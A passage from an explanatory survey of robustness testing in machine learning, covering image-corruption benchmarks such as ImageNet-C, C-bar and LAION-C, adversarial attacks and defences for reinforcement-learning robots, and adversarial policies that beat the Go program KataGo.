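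where c runs over random versions of the corruption. They used the minimum because a network can learn from rare examples. In one experiment the training pictures contained a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, and the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the mixture was impulse noise.

Mintun and colleagues trained networks with 512 combinations of nine simple augmentations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, networks tended to make fewer mistakes when their training pictures were closer to the corruption, with a rank correlation between distance and error above 0.6.

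If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and made a benchmark, ImageNet-C̄ ("C-bar"), from the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C. These ten include checkerboards, sparkles and concentric waves. They set the severities so that a network without special augmentation made about as many mistakes as on ImageNet-C, and fixed the whole procedure before seeing how any augmentation method performed.

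The table gives the error rates they measured for ResNet-50 networks. The last two columns give the error of the network without special augmentation minus each method's error.

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special augmentation | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
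| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Between an eighth and two thirds of each gain survived. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the picture, lost the most. On ImageNet-C it was level with AugMix, which mixes many kinds of alteration, but on the new corruptions it was four points behind. (The gains for ANT and the two DeepAugment rows are approximate, because those networks came ready-trained with other settings.)

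C-bar does not seem to be harder in general. Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks whose robustness comes mainly from something other than augmentation. Two did about three points better on C-bar, one did two points better, and two did slightly worse.

C-bar's results also depend on which corruptions its designers chose. Without the checkerboards and one type of noise, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had error rates of 57.3% and 57.2%, against 57.4% for the network without special augmentation. That type of noise probably should not have been included, since Mintun and colleagues concede that it resembles ImageNet-C's impulse noise and that their distance measure may have missed this. Patch Gaussian's small remaining gain may therefore not be evidence of general robustness.

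### New photographs instead of altered ones

Programs generated all the corruptions described so far. A classifier in use also meets unaltered photographs that differ from its training pictures in subject, setting or lighting. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) asked whether robustness to artificial changes predicts robustness to natural ones. They evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions. The natural tests included ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that other researchers had collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, and ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in varied scenes.

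Accuracy on the new photographs cannot be the measure by itself, because a classifier that is better at everything will also be better there. Taori and colleagues therefore drew a trend line through 78 standard classifiers, which gives the accuracy β to expect on the new photographs from a given accuracy on the old ones. A classifier's effective robustness is its distance above the line:

ρ = accuracy on the new set − β(accuracy on the old set).

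If classifiers that score 76% on the old set typically score 64% on the new one, a classifier that scores 76% on the old set and 66% on the new one has an effective robustness of two percentage points.

Among classifiers with special training, effective robustness to image corruptions correlated at only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. For robustness to small adversarial changes, the correlation was −0.05. Most methods that designers had proposed to improve robustness left their classifiers on or near the trend line.

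Training on far more varied pictures was the main exception, though the benefit was small and unreliable. A network trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained 1.5 points, while one trained on 300 million of Google's pictures lost 0.2. At best, extra data reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5.

Hendrycks was also the lead author of a reply, *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), which defends ImageNet-C as a controlled stand-in for real conditions. Its evidence includes tests on photographs that were blurry when taken. The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix, which had set a new record on ImageNet-C, also made the fewest mistakes on these photographs. Taori and colleagues themselves found that the same combination helped on a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, with an effective robustness of 11.2 points.

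Mintun and colleagues suggest that both sides may be right. Robustness to an artificial corruption should carry over to real pictures that resemble it, as simulated blur resembles real blur. ImageNetV2 is not a set of blurred or noisy photographs, so there is little reason to expect training on noise to help with it. A good ImageNet-C score is therefore reasonable evidence that a model will handle pictures taken through a dirty lens, but weak evidence that it will handle pictures taken in a new country.

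### Attacks missing from the training

The same gap between training and test appears when an attacker controls the fog or snow. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built attacks that adjust the settings of a visual effect instead of individual pixels. Snow falls at random in ImageNet-C, but they used a gradient search to set each flake's brightness. A light snowfall chosen this way reduces accuracy more than a heavy random one.

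Researchers trained 48 networks, each against one of eight attacks, and tested each network on all eight. A network scores 100 on an attack if it does as well as the best networks trained against that attack. Some networks were trained under an L-infinity limit, the usual cap on how much any one pixel value may change. Raising that limit from 4 to 16, on a scale from 0 to 255, increased their score on L-infinity attacks from 72.1 to 89.1 but lowered their average score on six held-out attacks from 42.3 to 37.5. A designer who tested only with L-infinity attacks would have picked the larger limit and made the network less robust, on average, to the other six.

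Training under an L2 limit, which caps the overall size of the change, did better, with a held-out average of up to 50.7. Training against both kinds of attack at once took twice as much computation and raised the average only to 50.9.

In an expanded 2023 version of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues offered 19 attacks and made eight the core of the ImageNet-UA benchmark. Designers may use the other eleven to tune a defence but must not train on the eight. A ResNet-50 trained against L-infinity attacks kept 38.9% accuracy under an L-infinity attack and averaged 10.0% over the eight. ConvNeXt-V2, a large modern network without adversarial training, scored 0.0% under the L-infinity attack and averaged 19.2% over the eight, so the networks rank in opposite orders on the two tests. ConvNeXt-V2 is much better at classifying ordinary photographs, which may explain part of its lead on the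 eight.

The average of 19.2% also includes a complete failure. ConvNeXt-V2 kept 39.1% accuracy when the attacker warped the picture but 0.0% when the attacker worked through JPEG compression, and a real attacker would choose JPEG. DeepAugment with AugMix, which does very well on ImageNet-C, averaged 1.8% on the eight attacks, hardly better than an ordinary ResNet-50. Robustness to random corruptions evidently gives little protection against corruptions that an attacker has optimised.

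### What a certificate covers

Some defences, called certified defences, come with a mathematical proof of the kind described in Section 1, so their guarantees do not depend on anyone's choice of attacks. Randomized smoothing was the first certified defence to work on images as large as ImageNet's, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves exactly how much robustness it guarantees.

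The method makes many copies of a picture, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, and runs an ordinary classifier on all of them. The most common answer wins. If the winning class has probability p_A, the runner-up has probability p_B and the noise has standard deviation σ, no change with an L2 length below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve to its left.

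Take two classes, σ = 0.5, and a picture whose noisy copies come out as "cat" 90% of the time. The copies form a cloud around the picture. An attacker who changes the picture moves the whole cloud, and wins once half of it lies in "dog" territory. The attacker gets there soonest if the border is a straight line directly ahead. For 10% of the cloud to lie beyond such a border, the border must be 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, which is 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64. Any shorter move leaves "cat" in the majority, whatever the real border looks like. (In practice the system estimates the 90% from a sample, so the guarantee has a small, known chance of being wrong.)

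On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of photographs against changes of length 0.5, 37% at length 1, and 12% at length 3.

But the perturbation sets behind these figures are small. A standard ImageNet picture has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Brightening every one of them by a single step out of 255 gives a change of length √150,528 / 255, or about 1.5, which is outside the guarantee for length 1. Two steps exceed length 3. The classifier very likely still classifies a slightly brighter picture correctly, but the proof does not cover this. Cohen and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the underlying classifier, Gaussian noise cannot certify anything beyond this L2 ball.

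An attacker can alter a picture by more than the certified L2 distance. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) describes changes that are large in L2 distance but hard for people to notice, and that caused certified classifiers to give wrong labels with strong certificates. A certificate guarantees only that all pictures close to the given one get the same label, so these certificates were valid even though the labels were wrong.

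Designers can define other sets of perturbations and prove robustness to those. *GSmooth* (2022), for example, extends smoothing to changes such as zoomed blur. Each proof still covers only the set its designer has described, and nobody has a formula for every kind of bad weather.

### When the training data is much of the web

ImageNet-C made sense for networks trained only on ImageNet's mostly clean photographs, but many newer models learn from hundreds of millions of pictures collected from the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that these collections already contain ImageNet-C's corruptions, so a high score may reflect familiarity with them. When they searched LAION-400M, a public collection of web images, for the names of the corruptions, they easily found noisy, blurred, snowy and pixelated pictures. They also measured the distance between LAION and ImageNet-C using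 FID, a standard measure of how different two collections of images are, and got about 40.

Their replacement, LAION-C, has a distance of about 70. It uses six artificial distortions that should be rare on the web. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. The rest add glitches, geometric shapes, stickers, or a checkerboard of light and dark squares.

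FID compares whole collections, so it cannot rule out a few thousand similar pictures among hundreds of millions. The experiment with impulse noise suggests that a small share could be enough, and glitch effects and photo mosaics do exist online. The evidence supports the claim that LAION-C is less familiar to these models than ImageNet-C, but not that it is wholly new to them.

Li and colleagues also used difficulty as a sign of unfamiliarity, which is weaker evidence because they had chosen the distortions partly for being difficult. They set the highest severity so that either people or one particular model, ViT-B, could only guess. Taori and colleagues had already seen better networks catch up quickly on a test set selected for difficulty. That set, ImageNet-A, consisted of photographs that a ResNet-50 had mislabelled, and better networks gained at least eight points on it for every point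 they gained on ImageNet.

To check that the distorted pictures were still recognisable, Li and colleagues trained a large model on the six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changed, from 99.8% to 99.2%, so nobody could have detected the extra training from that score.

They also compared 58 models with 19 people, who saw each picture for two and a half seconds. The best models matched the best person on three of the distortions and clearly did better on the other three. A few years earlier, people had done far better than any model on distorted pictures. Models have therefore become more robust to strange pictures, not just more familiar with blur. But the comparison uses the best of many models, so it is weak evidence about a typical one.

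### The case for a fixed benchmark

Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a shared list of corruptions because researchers could otherwise choose convenient ones or change the target after seeing their results. ImageNet-C took that choice away from designers, so someone whose method helps with noise but not fog has to report both results. The shared list also made the later criticism possible, because Mintun and colleagues needed a common test to measure how much each method lost. Designers made real progress with ImageNet-C in view, since AugMix and DeepAugment, both developed that way, kept more than half of their gains on unfamiliar corruptions.

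Some researchers think that ImageNet-C makes systems look too weak. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a review of how systems fit their stated targets too closely, quotes their objection that the benchmark treats each picture's corruption as new, even when the model has already processed many pictures with the same corruption. A camera with frost on its lens sends thousands of frosted pictures in a row, and a system could adjust to them. The objection applies more to fixed cameras than to a car that drives into fog and has to brake at once.

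Mintun and colleagues would keep fixed benchmarks but reserve some corruptions for the final test. They point out that ImageNet-C has only 15 types of corruption and that many augmentation methods combine only about ten basic alterations. These are tiny datasets by machine learning standards, and researchers would normally insist on separate sets for tuning and final testing. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four extra corruptions for tuning, but these closely resemble the other 15. Li and colleagues ask designers not to train on LAION-C except for analysis. However, the images are public, so training data collected from the web may include them without the designer knowing.

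## Reinforcement learning agents with falsified observations

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation of its surroundings, chooses an action, and gets a reward, a number that measures how well the action served the task. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, define the goal as learning a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the most reward over time. The return is the total reward from one run of the task. Many studies use HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot. Its agent observes 17 numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, and earns reward mainly by running forward. Agents trained on HalfCheetah usually reach returns of 4,000 to 7,000.

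Unlike an image classifier, which handles each photograph separately, an agent makes decisions that affect what it observes next. A false reading from a robot's joint sensor may do no harm at first but make the robot fall twenty steps later. Testers therefore have to search over whole sequences of false readings, and a weak search makes an agent look more robust than it is, as it does for a classifier.

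### An adversary between the sensors and the agent

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) set out the test that later studies adopted. At every step, an adversary replaces the agent's true observation with a false one. It can change every number in the observation by up to ε. This alters the agent's information about the robot's body but not the body itself. The adversary aims to minimize the agent's return, so the agent's worst-case robustness is its expected return against the most damaging adversary that respects ε.

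For robots, the limit on each observed value is ε times its standard deviation. With ε = 0.15, a joint angle with a standard deviation of 20 degrees may be off by up to 3 degrees.

Very small changes to its observations can make an ordinary agent fail. In the video game Pong, changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range turned a 21–0 win into a 21–0 loss. Random changes do far less damage than deliberate attacks. On Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, an ordinary agent's return was 4,620 with accurate observations, 4,480 with random noise, and 914 under the strongest attack.

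The neural network is only part of the problem. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), much the same team computed the best policy exactly for an agent crossing a small grid with traps. An adversary that misreported the agent's position by one square could still send it into a trap repeatedly. An agent that remembered its earlier observations and moves avoided almost all the harm.

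### Three attackers that learn

Early attacks relied on the critic, an estimate of future reward learned during the agent's training. If the critic was poor or had obfuscated gradients, the attack failed and the agent looked robust. On Walker2d, the ordinary agent scored 4,589 under the critic attack, higher than it scored under random noise.

Robust SARSA, the attack that cut this agent's return to 914, doesn't need the old critic. The attacker watches the finished agent and learns a new estimate, Q(s, a), of the return that follows when the agent takes action a in situation s. The attacker then shifts the observation so that the agent picks an action with a low Q. While Q is being trained, a penalty stops it from changing sharply when the action changes slightly, which makes its gradient a reliable guide to which way to shift the observation. However, Q measures the effect of only one bad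 action, after which the agent is expected to act normally, so the attack can miss a series of false readings that are harmless separately but together make the robot fall.

SA-RL, from the 2021 paper, plans over the whole run. It treats the victim agent and the simulator as a single environment and trains a second reinforcement learning agent in it as the attacker. The attacker's action is the shift it applies to the victim's observation, and whenever the victim receives a reward r, the attacker receives −r. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's network. With perfect training, it would find the true worst case. On HalfCheetah, Robust SARSA had cut an ordinary agent's return from 7,117 to 489, so the robot hardly moved. SA-RL cut it to −660, which means the robot ran backwards.

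SA-RL's attacker has to learn a shift for every number in the observation, so a large observation makes its task harder. Ant, a four-legged robot, has 111 numbers in its observation but only eight joints to move. In PA-AD, which Yanchao Sun and others introduced in 2022, the attacker instead learns which action to push the victim towards, and one gradient step then finds a shift that pushes it that way. The attacker has much less to learn, but it needs the victim's gradient, and a single step may not find the best shift.

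All three are adaptive attacks, since the tester trains a new attacker for each agent. The tester also has to choose the attacker's settings, such as the learning rate. An attacker with bad settings learns little, which makes the agent look more robust than it is.

### What the designers first reported

The first of the main defences, SA-Reg, adds a penalty during training for any change in behaviour that a permitted shift could cause. In symbols, the penalty for each observation s is

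the maximum, over all s′ within ε of s, of D(π(s), π(s′)),

where π(s) is the agent's probability distribution over actions and D measures how much two distributions differ. Zhang and colleagues proved that an attack cannot lower the return by more than a constant times the largest such difference. The constant is too large for the guarantee to help much. If rewards lose 1% of their value with each step of delay, a common choice, it is about 20,000 times the largest reward for one step, while the whole return cannot exceed 100 times that reward. The evidence for SA-Reg therefore came from attacks. On Walker2d it raised the worst return from 914 to between 2,076 and 2,468, depending on the version.

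When the team added SA-RL to its tests a year later, SA-Reg's worst return on Ant fell from 3,412 to 2,511. The Walker2d results are harder to interpret. In 2020, Robust SARSA cut one SA-Reg agent's return from 4,487 to 2,168. The 2021 paper lists what seems to be the same agent, with the same unattacked return, but reports that Robust SARSA cut that return only to 3,808 and SA-RL to 2,908. The worst return was therefore higher in 2021, even though the tests included an additional attack.

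The 2021 paper also introduced ATLA, which applies adversarial training to agents. The designer alternates between training an SA-RL attacker against the agent and training the agent against that attacker. The full version, which also included SA-Reg and a memory of past observations, had a return of 6,157 on HalfCheetah without an attack and 4,806 under the strongest attack.

Zhang and colleagues tested thoroughly by the standards of the time. They trained 21 agents for each set-up and reported the one with median robustness, after attacking it with 30 Robust SARSA attackers and 100 to 200 SA-RL attackers. But for ATLA agents, they searched only for attackers whose learning rates were between 0.3 and 3 times those of the attacker used in training, so the test excluded attackers that learned much faster or slower.

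Two other defences avoid training an attacker. Radial calculates limits on how far a permitted shift can move the agent's output. It then trains the agent on the worst case within those limits, where good actions are least likely and bad actions most likely. WocaR-RL trains an extra network to estimate the return under the worst permitted shifts and steers the agent towards actions that keep this estimate high.

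### 2,328 attackers for each agent

*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) re-tested these defences with far more attackers than earlier studies, which had typically used 30 to 200. Each agent faced 2,328 attackers: 1,296 PA-AD, 600 SA-RL and 432 Robust SARSA. These came from 776 combinations of settings, each run three times.

They first checked whether one set of attackers would work well against every defence. They ran PA-AD with 432 combinations of settings against six defences and listed the most damaging 5%, about 22 combinations, for each. They then compared the lists using Jaccard similarity, the number of entries two lists share divided by the number of distinct entries across both. Two lists of 22 that share four entries, for example, have a similarity of 4/40, or 0.1. The similarities were low, so settings that work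 well against one defence are a poor guide to what will work against another. A designer who tunes attackers' settings on an old defence and reuses them on a new one is in effect running a static attack, even though each attacker still trains against the new agent.

The table gives the returns in the main experiment. Of the two versions of ATLA, SA-ATLA trains against SA-RL attackers and PA-ATLA against PA-AD attackers. Advis is Andam and colleagues' own defence. The worst return is the lowest that any of the 2,328 attackers achieved.

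| Defence | HalfCheetah, unattacked | HalfCheetah, worst | Hopper, worst | Walker2d, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 | 3,796 | 1,129 | 401 |
| Radial | 4,054 | 4,028 | 859 | 543 |
| SA-ATLA | 5,401 | 343 | 869 | 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 | 1,934 | 615 | 1,624 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 | −89 | 596 | 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 | 4,111 | 1,569 | 2,155 |

On HalfCheetah, WocaR-RL had the highest return without attacks (5,666.4) and the lowest under attack (−88.8). SA-Reg, the oldest defence in the table, did better under attack than SA-ATLA and WocaR-RL on all three robots, and better than PA-ATLA on two.

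Across the 18 combinations of defence and robot, Robust SARSA gave the lowest return in ten, SA-RL in seven, and PA-AD, the newest attack, in only one, even though PA-AD had the most attackers. PA-ATLA on Walker2d shows the risk of testing a defence only against the attack used to train it. It kept a return of 3,736 under PA-AD, its training attack, and 1,624 under Robust SARSA. A designer who tested only with PA-AD would therefore have reported more than twice the return that PA-ATLA kept under Robust SARSA.

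### Worst cases that an average hides

A tester with hundreds of results for each agent has to decide how to summarise them. Andam and colleagues ranked five agents by their returns against 432 PA-AD attackers. The agent with the highest mean and median returns had earned almost nothing against a few attackers, yet it ranked above an agent that had no such failures.

Suppose five attackers leave agent A with returns of 100, 3,900, 4,000, 4,100 and 4,200, and agent B with 3,000, 3,100, 3,200, 3,200 and 3,300. Agent A has the higher mean, 3,260 against 3,160, and the higher median, 4,000 against 3,200. But an adversary who can try all five attackers will use the first one against agent A, reducing its return to 100.

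The minimum return shows this directly. Andam and colleagues also use conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance:

CVaR_α = the average return over the worst share α of attackers.

For α = 0.4, an agent's CVaR is the mean of its two lowest scores against the five attackers. Agent A's is (100 + 3,900)/2 = 2,000 and agent B's is (3,000 + 3,100)/2 = 3,050, so B now ranks first. With α = 0.2, CVaR is the minimum score, and with α = 1 it is the mean of all five.

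The choice of α can change the result. On Walker2d, Advis beats SA-Reg when α is 0.02 or less and loses when α is larger, so only a small share of the attackers ruin SA-Reg. Andam and colleagues suggest a small α for systems in which a rare failure would be unacceptable. CVaR also depends on which attackers the tester includes. If the tester adds five useless attackers that each leave agent A with 4,200, the worst 40% becomes four attackers out of ten. Agent A's CVaR then rises from 2,000 to 3,025, although its minimum is still 100.

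### How far to trust the re-test

Andam and colleagues tested their own defence, Advis, and it came first on all three robots. Advis uses runs recorded in training to estimate the agent's return under attack, giving more weight to runs that an attack would make more likely. If an attack would halve the probability of each of two actions in a run, that run counts a quarter as much.

For each of the six defences, they trained agents with many different settings, eliminated the weaker ones, ran the rest against all the attackers, and reported the settings that did best. They did not then test the selected agents on a held-out attack. Some of these agents may have done well partly by luck, and new attackers would probably lower their scores. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, had avoided this problem by choosing settings on one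 group of altered simulations and reporting results on eight others. The comparison may also favour Advis slightly, because it trained in five simulations at once and the older methods trained in two.

The minimum in the table is also less strict than it sounds. Andam and colleagues took care not to average away the most damaging attackers, but they summarised each attacker's 1,000 runs against the agent by the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters before averaging. An agent could therefore fall over immediately in a fifth of its runs without lowering its score.

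A larger difficulty is that they did not test the original agents. They rewrote every method for a newer version of the simulator and trained all the agents for two million steps, whereas the original ATLA agents had five million on HalfCheetah. SA-ATLA's worst return of 343 is best compared with the 2,170 in the 2021 paper. That paper's higher figure of 4,806 came from an agent that also had a memory and SA-Reg. SA-Reg's own worst return fell from 2,908 to 401 on Walker2d but rose from 3,028 to 3,796 on HalfCheetah. Adding attackers cannot raise an agent's worst return, so the new HalfCheetah agent must be better than the old one.

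Some of the original results may also have come from code that didn't match the published methods. Andam and colleagues found an error in one of the two search procedures in the original SA-Reg program, and later teams had copied the error along with the rest of the code. Radial's program used a different training formula from the one in its paper, and WocaR-RL's program left out a weighting that its paper describes.

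WocaR-RL's −88.8 is the figure most likely to mislead, because the re-test didn't use the complete method. Andam and colleagues say that WocaR-RL's designers included a weighted form of SA-Reg, which the re-test removed to measure each idea separately. In a companion paper with the same number of attackers, *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026), they combined WocaR-RL with SA-Reg. Its worst return rose from −88.8 to 4,396.7 on HalfCheetah and from 184.9 to 4,444.1 on Walker2d. Both new figures are higher than Advis's. The low returns in the re-test therefore show that the worst-case estimate gives little protection by itself, but they don't show that WocaR-RL's designers overstated the robustness of their complete method.

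The low overlap between attackers' settings is better evidence, because it compares attackers under the same conditions and does not depend on the old papers. It is less clear how many attackers a tester needs. Andam and colleagues ran Robust SARSA against PA-ATLA with 7, 14, 28 and 56 randomly chosen settings. None of these searches found a stronger attack than the full grid did, but they came closer as the number of settings grew. A few dozen varied attackers might be enough to find an attack that does most of the damage. That would matter to smaller research groups, since the full set takes about 1,382 hours of processor time for one defence on one robot.

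### Who chose ε, and why only observations

Even a perfect search would find the worst case only for the chosen ε. The designers of SA-Reg set ε at 0.075 for Hopper and 0.05 for Walker2d in 2020, and much the same team used 0.15 for HalfCheetah in 2021. Andam and colleagues kept these limits to make their results comparable with earlier ones. Researchers have therefore been comparing their defences within a perturbation set chosen by the designers of the first defence.

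Other limits give different results. Under Robust SARSA on Walker2d, doubling ε to 0.1 reduced Advis's worst return from 3,190 to 910. On Hopper, Advis led SA-Reg by 640 points at ε = 0.05 and by only 37 at ε = 0.1. Using one limit for every sensor also excludes some ordinary faults. The HalfCheetah test allows all 17 readings to be slightly wrong at once, but a sensor stuck at its average value will often be off by a full standard deviation, almost seven times the limit.

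*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) objects to testing only worst-case noise, and also examines more natural changes to what agents see. It concludes that certified adversarial training, including the version of SA-Reg for video games, limits how well agents generalise, and *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) repeats this conclusion. A designer who tests only within ε would not notice this limitation.

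An agent can also fail when its observations are accurate. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of more than 60 tasks in which the tester can disturb the agent's observations, rewards, actions or surroundings. For example, the tester can change gravity or wind, lengthen a robot's torso, or add a second robot arm that gets in the way. Gu and colleagues argue that researchers often test robust agents in one-off environments that may suit the proposed method too well.

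ATLA proved less robust than RSC, a method from 2023, on two robot-arm tasks in which the surroundings changed. In one, the distance to a door and the height of its handle varied together. In the other, an object's colour varied with its position. RSC's designers built it to handle misleading correlations, so these tasks suit RSC much as small sensor errors suit ATLA. The result shows that ATLA's protection doesn't extend to every kind of change, but it doesn't show that RSC is more robust in general.

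Vinitsky and colleagues studied disturbed actions, where an adversary adds a push to each of a robot's movements. In their example, a robot learns to walk east while an adversary controls the wind. If the wind at a given spot always comes from the north, the robot learns to push back northwards there, and it may lose its balance when the wind stops or changes direction. In their experiments, agents trained against a single adversary were highly exploitable by new ones, even though the new adversaries disturbed the same actions with the same strength. Training against several adversaries at once made the agents more robust. In games such as Go, the disturbance can come from an opponent whose style of play the agent never encountered in training.

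## Go programs beaten by opponents their makers did not train against

The strongest Go programs learn by self-play. A program plays many games against copies of itself, its designer trains it on the results, and the improved version plays the next batch. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi this way without studying human games, according to *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026).

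Self-play also usually limits training to positions that two copies of the program reach by playing each other, so the program gets no practice against a plan that no copy tries. The same paper cites a finding by Trudeau and Bowling that starting every game from the opening position can weaken training on important positions later in the game.

A Go program trained by self-play can be superhuman and still lose to some opponents. Self-play should reduce this risk, because if one copy of the program has a weakness, the other can learn to exploit it, and further training should then remove it. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) predicts that, with enough computing, self-play will explore a game like Go well enough to reach superhuman level. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) points out that idealised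 forms of self-play provably lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But the proof does not cover a neural network trained for a limited time.

### An opponent that never stands up

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested agents that other researchers had trained by self-play to control simulated robots. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. They kept the runner's policy fixed and trained a new blocker to beat it. They called such an opponent an adversarial policy. The new blocker could affect the runner's observations only by moving its own body, whereas the attackers in Section 4 falsified observations directly.

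The new blocker fell to the ground and lay there in a contorted position. It won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It had trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the runner.

To find out why this worked, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner. This handicapped the runner against a normal blocker, and it lost 78% of its games. But it won 99% against the adversarial blocker, so seeing that blocker's body had been making it fall. Strange behavior alone wasn't enough to beat the runner, since blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time.

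Gleave and colleagues trained the runner further against the adversarial blocker, which cut that blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. They then trained a second blocker against the improved runner. This blocker lay on the ground and tripped the runner, and it won at least as often as the first had.

These robots were not especially skilled, which left open the possibility that better agents would not have such weaknesses.

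### Training an adversary against KataGo

Wang and colleagues chose a much stronger target, KataGo, a free Go program that David Wu released in 2019. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program then searches ahead along the promising lines of play. The number of visits measures how much KataGo searches before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

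The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. During training and play, it could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's internal settings. Anyone with a copy of the program has at least this much access.

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary from scratch by having it play against frozen copies of KataGo. They trained it only on its own moves, because they wanted it to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played an early version of KataGo with no search, and whenever it won often enough, the researchers moved it on to a stronger version or one with more search.

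Two passes in a row end a game of Go, and the first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues blocked this tactic with a hand-written rule, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained a second adversary against the patched program.

The second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. When KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which takes more than an hour on a fast home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo, or 10% by a later estimate.

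No program plays Go perfectly, so each one can lose to some opponent. The adversary that beats KataGo wins only by exploiting a specific weakness that self-play had left in place. It is not a stronger Go player overall, since it loses to amateurs.

### The ring

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by filling the last empty point next to it.

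The adversary first places a small group where KataGo will surround it. KataGo's stones form a ring around the group, and the adversary surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which an amateur would do easily, but it plays elsewhere and the adversary captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

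More search reduces the weakness but doesn't remove it. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, includes positions where KataGo still missed the right move after a billion visits.

Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves.

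People can use the method as well. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it by studying the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically any opponent. Other players have since used the method against several more programs.

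### Three defences

Wu began training KataGo against the ring in December 2022. At first, 0.08% of its self-play games started from hand-written positions with a ring under attack, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, KataGo beat the original adversary in 94.1% of games even without search. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved networks, it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

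Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo and tested two defences of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, a follow-up by an overlapping team. The table gives the win rates of adversaries trained against each defended network, including the result from May 2023. The last column compares the adversary's total training, including that of any older adversary it started from, with the network's.

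| Defended network | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's computing, as a share of the network's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 (ring attack) | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 (gift attack) | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence (last attacker) | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
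| Nine rounds of attack and defence (separate attacker) | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

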